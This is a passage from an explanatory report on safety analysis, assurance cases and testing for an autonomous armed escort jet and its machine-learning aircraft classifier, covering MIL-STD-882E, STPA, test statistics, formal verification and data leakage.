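| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and supplies no safety information | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

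The standard defines "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently than the weapons directive does. Under the standard, an autopilot that nobody can override in time is autonomous software, even on an unarmed aircraft.

The index sets the minimum amount of analysis and testing, and the standard assigns a risk level to software that has not had it:

| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is incomplete |
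|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2 | Analyse requirements, architecture and design; test safety in depth | Serious |
| 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 4 | Test safety | Low |
| 5 | None | Not a safety matter |

A wrong missile release by the escort jet could kill people, so its severity is catastrophic. In assisted mode, the pilot has to complete the release command by selecting the target. If the jet also has several independent safeguards, the software is in category 3 and its index is 2. In defensive mode, the software can fire by itself. It is in category 2 if the pilot or an independent safeguard has time to stop a bad shot, and in category 1 if not. Both categories give an index of 1, so engineers have to analyse the code itself. If the two modes share the code, it has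 to meet the requirements for index 1 even if pilots rarely use defensive mode.

A programme manager who is short of time does not have to do all this work. The rule allows the manager to leave the code unexamined if the acquisition executive, a senior official, agrees to accept a high risk.

When engineers find a defect, the standard's optional guidance rates its risk by how many independent safeguards or human actions could still prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap. The risk is high if there are none, serious if there is one, medium if there are two and low if there are three. The escort jet's programme office could be tempted to count safeguards that don't qualify. For example, a rule that confines shots to a certain area would not protect a tanker inside that area, and a pilot who sees only the classifier's label for the tanker is not an independent check on the classifier.

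### Machine learning and the missing successor

Code analysis works poorly on the learned component that classifies aircraft. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and an engineer can read them all without finding out why it mistakes a tanker for a bomber. According to slides from a 2023 talk, published by NDIA, Military Standard 882E contained no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision.

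That revision has been slow. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, describe a joint working group, chartered in September 2021, that could recommend revising the standard, replacing it with a civilian one or combining the two. By October 2024 its technical team had identified 62 gaps in the standard. If the department chose revision, the Air Force would write a new edition, 882F, and later an 882G. The department does not appear to have issued 882F by early December 2026.

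The only change so far is the September 2023 amendment on civilian harm, which a standards catalogue lists as current under the title *MIL-STD-882E Change 1*. According to *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)* (DeLuca and Vega, 2024), the amendment adds a definition that includes damage to the services civilian life depends on, and directs programmes to identify requirements for reducing civilian harm and pass them on to their contractors. That matters for the escort jet, whose missiles could hit an airliner, but it does not help an engineer decide what to do instead of reading the classifier's code.

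Other official documents fill only part of the gap:

- The department's instruction on engineering directs programmes to a software safety handbook from 2010, before deep learning came into wide use.
- A February 2025 guidebook covers developmental testing of AI-enabled systems, according to DAU's *Policies and Guides Change Log*, kept by the Defense Acquisition University. The September 2025 guidebook does the same for autonomous systems. Neither amends the standard's tables.
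- A new edition of the military's airworthiness criteria came out on 29 May 2026. *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2026), a post by the consultancy Dayton Aerospace, explains that it separates the checks an aircraft needs before flight testing from those it needs before operations. Airworthiness concerns whether an aircraft can fly safely, which is a different question from whether it fires at the right target.

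Engineers in the services have been adapting the existing methods themselves. Nagy, Sivapragasam and Edwards (2021), in *Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) and Subsystem Hazard Analysis (SSHA)*, presented a Navy trial of two of the standard's analyses on machine-learning functions, while the Navy's weapons safety office was looking into a policy for such functions. Three years later, the Army's aviation engineers were working on a similar problem. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI based Mission Software Applications* (2024), from the defence technical information centre DSIAC, criticises sweeping policy changes "lacking detailed guidance". Until 882F appears, each programme has to decide for itself how much analysis of a learned component is enough, and the officials accepting the risk have no common standard for judging that decision.

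### When every part works

Engineers can use two traditional methods to look for hazards caused by failures. In a failure modes and effects analysis, they list the parts of a system, the ways each part can fail and the effects of each failure. In a fault tree analysis, they start from a mishap and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

Suppose a missile can leave the escort jet by accident only if a stray electrical signal reaches the launcher while an arming relay is stuck closed. If each fault has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring on a given flight, and the faults are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 100 million. The fault tree shows engineers where to look for trouble, such as a single power surge that could cause both faults and invalidate the calculation. Fault trees work well for finding ways a missile could launch without a command, but they are much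 less useful when the software itself commands a shot at a friendly tanker.

The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems that integrated systems can fail "despite 'fully functioning' components". One of its examples is an acoustic communications array that interferes with a sonar sensor, even though each device could pass a test on its own.

The guidebook recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a four-step method developed by Nancy Leveson and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Engineers using STPA treat safety as a problem of control. They look for commands that would be dangerous in a particular situation, even if nothing has broken.

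The team first agrees on the losses it must prevent. For the escort jet, these include the deaths of people nobody meant to target and the loss of the crewed fighter because the jet failed to defend it. The team then describes the hazardous states that could lead to each loss, such as the jet firing at an aircraft its orders don't cover, or holding fire while an enemy missile approaches.

**Control structure.** The team draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. The commander gives the pilot an area and rules of engagement. The pilot switches defensive mode on and off and can order the jet to cease fire. The jet's software sends the release command to the launcher. Information flows back from the radar and cameras through the classifier to the software, and then over the radio link to the pilot's display. Each controller, human or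 software, acts on a picture of the situation that may be wrong or out of date.

**Unsafe control actions.** The team takes each command in the diagram and asks four questions about it. For the release command, the answers might be:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The software does not give it | An enemy missile is approaching the fighter and the jet holds fire |
| The software gives it | The jet fires at a friendly tanker |
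| The timing or order is wrong | The jet fires just after the pilot has ordered it to cease fire |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The jet stops sending guidance updates to a missile in flight, and the missile locks on to a different aircraft |

The last question does not quite fit a release command, which is instantaneous, so the team applies it to the guidance that follows the release.

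**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the team works out how each unsafe action could come about. A broken sensor or a classifier error could make the jet fire at the tanker, but the team might also find a scenario in which no part fails and everyone follows their orders. The tanker's crew switch off their identification transmitter, as their orders require near enemy territory. The radar detects the tanker correctly, and the classifier labels it "large aircraft, type unknown", which is the right answer at that range. A software rule treats any unknown aircraft that approaches the formation without a friendly code as a threat. The pilot's display shows a threat, the pilot has seconds to object, and the jet fires.

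The functional hazard analysis in Military Standard 882E also starts from what a system does, and the standard's software guidance covers functions that run at the wrong time or in the wrong order. But that analysis is one of the standard's optional tasks, so a contractor has to perform it only if the contract specifies it.

STPA does not produce probabilities, so the team still has to place each hazard in the risk matrix by other means. It also depends on people imagining the right scenarios, and a team with no tanker crew on it may never think of the switched-off transmitter. The methods work best together, with fault trees for accidental release and STPA for deliberate release at the wrong target.

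This kind of analysis is still needed when software is separated into compartments. *Air Force Publishes Open Architecture Standards for Mission Systems, Autonomy* (Smith, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Air Force published two reference designs that keep mission software apart from safety-critical flight systems. That separation should help stop a faulty targeting update from crashing the escort jet. But it would not have saved the tanker, because the dangerous command came from the mission software while the flight systems worked normally.

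### From hazards to requirements

A scenario helps a designer when it leads to a requirement that a tester can check. In the guidebook, the department says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent, subjective or untestable. Hardware, power and communications are easier to specify.

The guidebook illustrates the problem with a robot arm that must avoid objects while picking up a tool. Engineers without experience of autonomy may write both "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", which conflict because the tool is an object. If they replace the first rule with a list of objects to avoid, the list will omit unexpected objects. They may instead delete the behaviour from the requirements as untestable, leaving the designer to guess what the arm needs to do.

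Requirements for the escort jet can contain the same mistakes. "The jet shall engage only hostile aircraft" is too broad, because it does not define "hostile" or the conditions in which the rule must hold, and no number of tests could confirm it. "The jet shall not fire on the aircraft types in list X" is too narrow, because it leaves out any airliner introduced after the list was written. Such mistakes often happen because people leave assumptions unstated. A human pilot knows without being told that friendly tankers may stop transmitting near the enemy, but a software designer needs that in writing.

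The hazards in the missile-release analysis could lead to these requirements instead, with invented figures:

1. In defensive mode, the jet shall not release a missile unless the predicted point of impact is at least 5 kilometres inside the area the pilot has entered.
2. Permission to fire in defensive mode shall end 10 minutes after the pilot last confirmed it.
3. The software shall not treat an aircraft as hostile solely because it transmits no friendly identification code.

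The first two requirements set numerical limits for the weapons directive's rule that engagements must stay within the intended time and area. Testers can check the area limit by placing simulated targets on both sides of the boundary and adding errors to the jet's navigation. To check the time limit, they can cut the radio link, wait 11 minutes and present a valid target. To check the identification rule, they can present the software with aircraft that are silent but otherwise harmless.

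These requirements can still conflict with the jet's purpose. If an enemy jams the radio link for 11 minutes, the time limit leaves the fighter undefended, which is the other loss the team agreed to prevent. The engineers could allow more time, or let the jet keep firing after the limit, but only at missiles already approaching the fighter. They can describe the consequences of each option, but the users and the officials who accept the risk have to choose one. Enforcing the chosen limit in flight is a separate design problem.

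None of the three requirements specifies how often the classifier may be wrong. A useful requirement would set a maximum error rate for named groups of aircraft at stated ranges, angles and weather conditions, and the programme would need enough evidence to show that the classifier meets it. The directive does not explicitly require such a limit. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "concrete, testable requirements" for every non-AI part of a weapon. For AI, the same official works with the Chief Digital and AI Officer on testable requirements for the department's ethical principles. An accuracy requirement could come from that work, because reliability is one of the principles.

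## Deciding how much evidence is enough

Once the escort jet has requirements that testers can check, someone has to decide how many checks are enough and whether passing them would show that the jet is safe. The Department of Defense's guidebook on testing autonomous systems recommends answering both questions in an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. The evidence can include flight tests, simulations, design documents and mathematical proofs. British defence officials require a safety case (an assurance case about safety) before they approve a new system, according to *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020).

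### Building a small assurance case

*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes an assurance case as a tree. The top is a claim, a statement about the system that is either true or false. Sub-claims sit below it, with an argument for why they together establish the main claim, and the evidence is at the bottom. Each step also rests on assumptions, which need evidence of their own.

In an invented example, the claim is that the escort jet will not leave its assigned area, and the flight software turns the jet back when it comes within 6 kilometres of the boundary. The jet is flying straight at the boundary at 250 metres per second, and its turn doubles the load on the wings. It travels another 3.7 kilometres towards the boundary during the turn. A tailwind of 50 metres per second adds 1.2 kilometres, and a two-second delay in starting the turn adds 0.6, for a total of 5.5 kilometres.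 If the jet's navigation is also wrong by 0.3 kilometres, the total is 5.8, and the jet stays inside the boundary by 200 metres.

The engineers can turn this calculation into four sub-claims:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The boundary in the jet's computer matches the area the commander assigned | Checks of the loaded coordinates against the written order | The commander does not change the area while an enemy is jamming the radio link |
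| The jet knows its position to within 0.3 km | Ground radar tracks from flights with jammed satellite navigation | Jamming in combat lasts no longer than in the tests |
| The software orders a turn 6 km from the boundary | Tests or a proof of the turn-back code | The jet carries the same version of the code |
| The jet gets no more than 5.5 km closer after that order | Test flights at top speed and full weight | The tailwind is no stronger than 50 metres per second |

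If all four sub-claims are true, the turn keeps the jet inside the area. But the main claim also depends on the jet having no other way out. It could lose control after an engine failure, or a routine for dodging missiles could override the turn. The engineers can use their hazard analysis to argue that they have covered every such route, but if the analysis missed one, the main claim can be false even though all four sub-claims are true. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step of the argument to be deductive, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the sub-claims are. Where engineers cannot achieve that, they should mark the gap.

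Evidence also varies in strength. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend asking how much likelier a test result would be if the claim were true than if it were false. One measure they discuss is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | not c) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A score near 1 means strong evidence for the claim, a score near 0 means weak evidence, and a negative score means evidence against the claim.

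Suppose the jet's probability of passing a turning test on a calm day is 99% if the fourth sub-claim is true and 95% if it is false. Passing then scores only 0.02. If the probabilities in a strong tailwind are 99% and 20%, passing scores 0.66. Bloomfield and Rushby usually advise against putting numbers on these probabilities, but even rough labels such as "high" and "low" would be enough to show that calm-day flights are poor evidence for this sub-claim.

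The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) sponsored a project that used an assurance case for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes and cables. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers broke the vehicle's mission down in a structured argument. They also verified the neural networks that interpret its sonar images, and aspects of the complete control system. The vehicle was a low-cost research platform, so the project shows that engineers can combine these methods, but not that they have done so for a weapon.

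The department's guidebook lists the drawbacks of assurance cases as the time and money they take, their growing complexity, and the difficulty of judging how much confidence the whole argument deserves.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

The main objection to assurance cases is that the people who write them start with the conclusion. A programme office that needs the escort jet approved will look for evidence that it is safe, and may overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, as probably the best-known critic. She also objects to engineers writing the argument after finishing the design, when it is too late to improve much. Producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible, according to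 research cited in Hobbs's *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015).

In the best-known example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. Leaking fuel had ignited on an exposed hot pipe, according to *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), a speech by Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce but "missed the key dangers", according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. The people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

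Defenders and critics of safety cases can both cite the Nimrod loss. The review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, according to a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Defenders can therefore blame the execution and not the method. But the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case were careless because they believed the aircraft was safe, and escort jet engineers with a long record of clean test flights could make the same mistake. The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations but rejected that one, according to *5 years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014), a presentation by the UK Military Aviation Authority.

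Supporters of assurance cases reply that people outside the programme should challenge the argument, and that its authors should record every serious doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby consider competent outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but point out that their reviews are usually occasional and mostly come near the end. They therefore want the authors to search for doubts, which they call defeaters, throughout development. For example, the evidence may be too weak to support the claim, or some of it may contradict the claim. The authors can also write a counter-case, which argues for the opposite conclusion.

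Someone writing a counter-case for the escort jet would argue that the jet *will* leave its area. They could point out that high-altitude winds can reach 100 metres per second. With that much wind behind it, the jet would need about 7.3 kilometres to turn back and would cross the boundary. The engineers could respond by starting the turn 8 kilometres before the boundary or by banning flights in such winds. They would then record the doubt and their response in the assurance case. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the source of the example diagram in the department's guidebook, says the doubts recorded should include whether personal bias has affected the case.

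This works only if the person looking for doubts wants to find them. A team facing a deadline can record ten minor doubts and answer them all without raising a serious one. The escort jet's case therefore needs to be challenged by someone who doesn't report to the programme manager, and the cuts to the operational test office have left fewer people in that position.

Habli and colleagues call the criticism about bias credible, and they found little empirical evidence that safety cases improve safety. They add that most other safety activities also lack such evidence, because it is very hard to collect. The best reason to use assurance cases is that a written argument gives critics specific steps to challenge, which a stack of test reports does not.

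An assurance case also leaves open how strong the evidence must be. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied Bloomfield and Rushby's method to a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks, and found that practitioners had to choose their own thresholds. They can at least calculate how much testing a threshold would require when the evidence is a run of tests without a failure, which is a common kind.

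### What a run of clean tests proves

Suppose each trial is a randomly chosen mission, and the escort jet has the same probability *p* of failing each one. Its probability of passing one trial is 1 − *p*. If the trials are independent, meaning one result does not affect the next, its probability of passing *n* in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Testers want to rule out a jet whose failure probability is *p* or worse. They can never do so with certainty, because a bad jet may get lucky. Instead they choose enough trials that a jet this bad would have no more than a 5% chance of passing them all:

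(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − *p*) is negative, gives:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure probability of 1%, the answer is 298.07, which testers round up to 299. Other targets give:

| Failure probability to rule out | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

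Dividing 3 by the failure probability *p* gives roughly the number of failure-free trials needed to show, with 95% confidence, that the true probability is no higher than *p*. This works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small. Showing a failure probability ten times lower therefore takes about ten times as many trials.

Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a jet with the chosen failure probability or higher would fail this test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean the jet has a 95% chance of being safe.

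The same method works for failures per hour. If failures occur at a constant rate *r*, the chance of none in *T* hours is e^(−*rT*). Setting that chance to 0.05 gives *T* = 3.0 / *r*, so ruling out a rate of one failure per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours without a failure. One jet would have to fly continuously for 34 years. A fleet of 100 jets, each flying 300 hours a year, would need ten years without a single failure.

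A programme that relied on testing alone would need 2,995 failure-free trials to show that a hazard is no more likely than "remote", using the example figures in Military Standard 882E, and about three million to show that it is "improbable".

A jet that meets the requirement can also fail the test. Suppose the failure probability must be below 1% and the jet's true figure is 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. The jet still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. If testers plan in advance to allow one failure, they need 473 trials for the same confidence. If they fix a fault after a failure, they must restart the count, because the earlier trials were of a different version of the jet.

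### When the result stops applying

The 299 trials support a claim only about the kinds of missions testers sampled. Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation on 2% of real missions, and the escort jet leaves its area on half of those but stays inside it on all others. Its overall failure probability is 1%, but testers who fly only with working navigation won't see a failure however many trials they run.

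Testers cannot sample every kind of mission. The Department of Defense estimates in its guidebook that weather, terrain, background traffic, enemy actions and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of different situations. Testers can still estimate an overall failure rate from a random sample, provided it matches real use, but few of the trials will include any particular rare combination.

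An enemy makes the sampling problem worse. Suppose a decoy fools the jet's classifier only when it approaches from directly below, which happens in 1 of every 1,000 random encounters. A test of 299 random trials has a 74% chance of never including that approach. If the enemy discovers the weakness, it can send every decoy from below and raise the failure probability from 0.1% to nearly 100% without any change to the jet. A failure rate measured against past tactics is therefore weak evidence of how the jet will perform against an enemy that looks for its weaknesses.

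Changing the software can also make old results irrelevant. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a tool that judges whether software has passed its tests. Engineers have checked the tool thoroughly, but only against the previous version of the software. If the requirements have since changed, those checks are no evidence that the tool can judge software against the new requirements. After an update to the escort jet's classifier, the programme must either show that the change could not affect the earlier results or rerun the trials. With monthly updates, rerunning all 299 trials each time would take 3,588 trials a year.

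The assurance case also needs updating. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) cites research that this upkeep is largely manual, costly and prone to error. The team built a tool that regenerates parts of the argument when the results of a mathematical check change, and tried it on an example involving a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Such a tool can replace an outdated result, but engineers still have to decide whether the new one is good enough.

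### Choosing more informative tests

The department's rules require testers to use scientific test and analysis techniques, a set of statistical methods that includes designed experiments. In a designed experiment, testers vary several conditions at once in a planned pattern, so each flight provides information about all of them.

Suppose testers want to study seven conditions, each with two settings, such as day or night, clear or cloudy, and a working or jammed radio link. There are 128 possible combinations. With a standard design of 16 flights, they can try each setting eight times and, for any three conditions, try every combination of settings twice. To estimate how much a condition affects the jet's performance, they compare the eight flights at one setting with the eight at the other. If they changed one condition at a time, each comparison would use only a few of the 16 flights,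 and the estimate would be less precise.

A failure that needs four particular settings at once, such as a silent tanker at night, in cloud, with the radio link jammed, may not appear in any of the 16 flights. The design also doesn't reduce the number of flights needed to show that failures are rare. Even if the 16 flights count as a random sample, completing them all without a failure rules out only a failure probability of about 17% or more. Designed experiments are best for finding out which conditions matter, so that testers can concentrate later flights on them. In the guidebook, the Department of Defense says that these experiments take extra time and money to plan and require people who know statistics, but it expects the more efficient testing to make up for the planning in most cases.

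In a boundary search, a computer looks for the conditions at which the jet's behaviour changes from safe to unsafe. In the turn-back example, the jet stays inside its area with a tailwind of 50 metres per second and leaves it with one of 100. The computer can simulate 75, keep the half of the range that contains the change, and repeat. After seven simulations, it has located the change to within 0.4 metres per second. Real searches cover many conditions at once and use more elaborate statistics, but they also concentrate on conditions near the boundary. Testers can then fly the real jet near that boundary, where they will learn more than from flights it is almost certain to pass.

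The search does not produce a failure rate, because it is designed to pick difficult cases. It can also miss a small unsafe region far from the edge it is following. The department says the programme needs sufficiently realistic models and has to pay to connect them to the statistical tools. If the simulated jet turns more tightly than the real one, the search will find the edge in the wrong place. The tools the guidebook points to include the Range Adversarial Planning Tool, which is described in a 2017 article on unmanned vehicles for the fleet.

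### Proving small parts correct

Testing checks only a sample of what software does, whereas formal verification proves mathematically that the software always meets a precise specification. One technique, model checking, examines every state that a model of the system can reach. For the escort jet, engineers might prove that the turn-back code always orders a turn when the recorded distance to the boundary falls below 6 kilometres. The proof would cover every possible input, including inputs no tester had thought of.

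The department's well-documented example is the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. In 2013, hackers hired by DARPA showed they could crash the helicopter or divert it anywhere, according to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software around seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can reach. Researchers had proved that seL4 follows its specification and prevents programs running on it from altering data without permission.

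The hackers then had six weeks to break in again and failed, according to *HACMS*, DARPA's account of the programme. DARPA next gave them control of the camera software, but they could not get into any other part of the system from there. The engineers repeated the attack in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and the helicopter kept flying safely. DARPA has since used the tools on satellites and self-driving convoy trucks.

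The proof covered much less than the whole helicopter. It did not show that the camera software was secure, and the engineers expected it to have flaws. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* acknowledges that the link between the proofs and the security of the complete system remained informal. The proof also addressed only whether programs were kept apart, not whether the helicopter made good decisions. On the escort jet, a similar proof could show that hacked camera software cannot rewrite the assigned boundary, but not that the camera has correctly identified a tanker or that the navigation system has the right position when the turn-back code reads it.

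The Department of Defense guidebook lists three drawbacks of formal verification: it requires expensive specialists and tools, needs heavy computation for large systems, and is poorly suited to complex interactions in the physical world. But *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a paper by the developers of the seL4 kernel, concludes that teams can now build systems on seL4 for less than the cost of traditional testing. Both can be right, because the programme reused a kernel that researchers had already spent years proving. A programme that has to prove new code from scratch will probably cost more.

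### Measuring progress

A performance growth curve shows whether a system is improving as engineers find and fix its faults. Testers count events such as major failures, wrong decisions and losses of control, plot them against test time and fit a curve to predict future performance. Unlike the zero-failure calculation, this method can use results from successive versions, because it measures the change between them.

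Suppose the total number of failures grows with the square root of the hours flown. The escort jet would have 10 failures in the first 100 hours, 20 by 400 hours and 40 by 1,600 hours. Under this model, the failure rate after *T* hours is 1 / (2√*T*), or one failure every 80 hours at 1,600 hours. Halving the rate takes four times as many total hours. To reach one failure every 1,000 hours, the programme would need 250,000 hours of testing and repairs at the same pace. A manager who saw that curve early would have good reason to redesign the jet instead of continuing to fix one fault at a time.

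The forecast holds only if the trend continues. A new sensor or a move from desert to sea can change the trend, and a curve based on common failures may not help predict a rare one that kills people. In its guidebook, the department mainly lists mistakes in producing the curve: choosing an unsuitable model, estimating its values badly and ignoring its assumptions. It adds that most models do not account for changes in the environment and that simple ones may not suit complex systems.

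### Certifying one task at a time

Trainee pilots fly solo before they can do everything, qualifying for simple tasks first and harder ones later. The Department of Defense recommends considering the same approach for autonomous systems. Under this approach, testers evaluate a system on a particular task in realistic conditions. Officials certify it for that task if it does well enough and withhold certification for tasks where the evidence is too weak.

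The escort jet might first be certified to fly between two bases through closed airspace. Later certificates could cover flying in formation, then assisted mode, and finally defensive mode over open ocean. Each certificate would require evidence about a narrower range of conditions than a claim that the whole jet is safe, and the services could use the jet for simple work while testing continues. The certificates would not replace the senior approval that the weapons directive may require.

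The comparison with a trainee has limits. An instructor can expect a pilot who lands well in a light crosswind to recognise a dangerous one and go elsewhere, but software that passes the light-crosswind test may not recognise that it has left the conditions in which it was certified. Tasks can also interact, so testers need to check the moment when the jet switches from flying in formation to defending the fighter, as well as each task separately. Small risks add up too. If a mission involves five independent tasks, each with a 1% chance of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 4.9%.

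The department lists several drawbacks of the method. Realistic scenarios and measures take work to design, using them requires simulators, test sites and experts, and judging complex decisions involves some subjectivity. The department also warns that the method assumes a system will keep gaining abilities, which some systems do not need to do. A programme under pressure faces another risk. Once a squadron is using the escort jet every day, commanders may want to switch on defensive mode before testers have the evidence to certify it.

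## Testing the machine-learning component

A limit on the escort jet classifier's errors is useful only if testers can measure those errors fairly. Because the classifier learned from examples, its score depends on which examples the testers choose and whether it was trained on them.

DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets rules for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as radar images marked "tanker" or "bomber". DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), called "the AI guidebook" below, gives separate advice to developmental testers. It explains that nobody can test a supervised-learning model exhaustively, because engineers have no theory that predicts how the model will behave between the cases they have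 tried, and a very small change in its input can produce a sharply different output.

### Four sets of data

In its manual, DoD divides the data into four sets. The model learns from the training set, which for the escort jet might be 80,000 labelled images that are real, synthetic or a mix of both. The classifier predicts a label for each image, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers to bring the predictions closer to the correct labels. A model with millions of these numbers can memorise its examples, and DoD does not allow anyone to use this set to judge operational performance.

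Developers use the validation set to check whether the model generalizes beyond its training examples, and to choose settings such as the number of layers in a neural network. This set comes from the same population as the training set. For the escort jet, it might contain images from other flights with the same radar.

Once training is complete, developers and testers run the model on the same test set so that they measure the same thing. The test set may come from the same population as the training data, in which case a good score shows only that the classifier can handle new images of the kind it learned from.

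Only the testers use the independent test set. The developers never see it, and it shares no examples with the other three sets. It must represent real operations and include familiar and unfamiliar examples, and it should allow for erroneous inputs. The escort jet's set might contain a tanker type that entered service last year, aircraft seen through heavy rain, and images corrupted by a faulty sensor. The department expects the set to grow over time.

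The testers get access to the training data, so they can measure how far their own examples differ from it. In the AI guidebook, DoD warns that if the test data is too similar to the training data, testers learn little about how the model performs in other conditions. It also warns that if the test data is too different, the model may fail in ways that teach them little. Measures of similarity are still a research topic, so much of the comparison depends on expert judgement.

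The manual contains no minimum score, so each programme has to set its own in the requirements. Even a perfectly designed independent test cannot make up for a requirement that is too weak.

### When the sets leak into each other

Most data leakage makes a model look better than it is. If training images get into the validation set, developers cannot tell whether a classifier has learned general patterns or memorised those images, and they may choose the version that memorised the most.

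Repeated use of the test set causes a less obvious leak. Suppose developers build 20 versions of the classifier, each with a true accuracy of 90%, and test them all on the same 100 images. If the versions make independent errors, the best will score about 95% by luck. Developers who keep that version and report its score overstate its accuracy by about five points, even if no test images were copied into the training data. Scores become less reliable the more often developers reuse the test set.

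The independent test set can also leak into the training data. If testers give developers the images the classifier got wrong to use in retraining, those images become training data, and the testers need new ones.

A programme can also follow the manual's wording and still let training data leak into the test set. A camera on the jet takes many pictures of the same aircraft every second. If engineers divide the pictures at random, one frame may go into the training set and an almost identical one into the independent set. The test is then hardly independent, even though the two sets have no picture in common. Shaya (2026) warns of this problem with radar images in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, since views of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates. It is safer to divide the data by flight or location than by image.

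Test results can depend heavily on how data are divided between training and testing. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026), in *SULAND_v2*, describe an earlier mine-clearance project in which software looked for small landmines in drone photographs. Its accuracy was 99.3% on a test set that the researchers had only partly withheld from training, and 71.5% on one they had withheld completely. Differences in scenery and in how visible the mines were probably caused some of the drop, but a test set that overlaps with the training data also hides the software's weakness in handling those differences.

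Bad labels can also make a detector's score too low, leading testers to blame the detector for labeling errors. When Lekhak and colleagues checked a public landmine dataset frame by frame, they found missing mines, misplaced boxes and, in the images from unfamiliar terrain, two mine types with their labels swapped. Refining the labels raised the scores of one family of detectors on familiar terrain by 15 to 20 percentage points. Correcting the swap raised their average score on unfamiliar terrain by about 25 points.

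### Recall, false alarms and precision

Three measures describe how well a recogniser finds targets:

- Recall is the share of real targets that the model finds.
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the model wrongly reports as targets.
- Precision is the share of the model's alerts that are right.

Suppose the escort jet's sensors detect 10,000 objects during a campaign, including airliners, friendly aircraft, birds and patches of cloud. Only 50 are hostile aircraft. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On average, it produces these results:

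| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 47.5 | 2.5 | 50 |
| Not hostile | 99.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,950 |
| Total | 147 | 9,853 | 10,000 |

The classifier makes about 48 correct detections and 100 false ones, so its precision is 47.5 / 147, or 32%. About two out of three alerts are wrong, even though the classifier detects 95% of targets and raises false alarms on only 1% of non-targets. Non-targets outnumber targets by 199 to 1, so 1% of the non-targets is more objects than 95% of the targets. To make 90% of its alerts correct without losing recall, the classifier would have to limit false alarms to about 1 in 1,900 non-targets.

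Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This classifier labels 99.0% of the objects correctly, but one that never raised an alert would score 99.5%. DoD makes the same point in the AI guidebook with the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which is useless even though it is nearly always correct.

The make-up of the test set can also hide it. If testers use 5,000 hostile aircraft and 5,000 other objects, the same classifier makes 4,750 correct detections and 50 false ones, for a precision of 99%. Testers who report precision therefore need to state how common targets were in the test and recalculate precision for the proportion of targets they expect in combat.

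Developers usually have to trade recall against precision, and a single combined score can hide which one they sacrificed. The F1 score, a common example, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A classifier with 95% recall and 60% precision scores 0.74, the same as one with 60% recall and 95% precision. The first raises many false alarms, while the second misses 40% of the hostile aircraft. The AI guidebook asks testers to find out which error matters more to the system's future users, and to check that developers trained the model accordingly.

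Reporting recall and precision separately still doesn't distinguish minor false alarms from dangerous ones. A hundred false alarms about birds waste the pilot's attention, but one about an airliner could lead to hundreds of deaths. The escort jet's testers therefore need separate results for airliners, tankers and other aircraft that must never be shot down.

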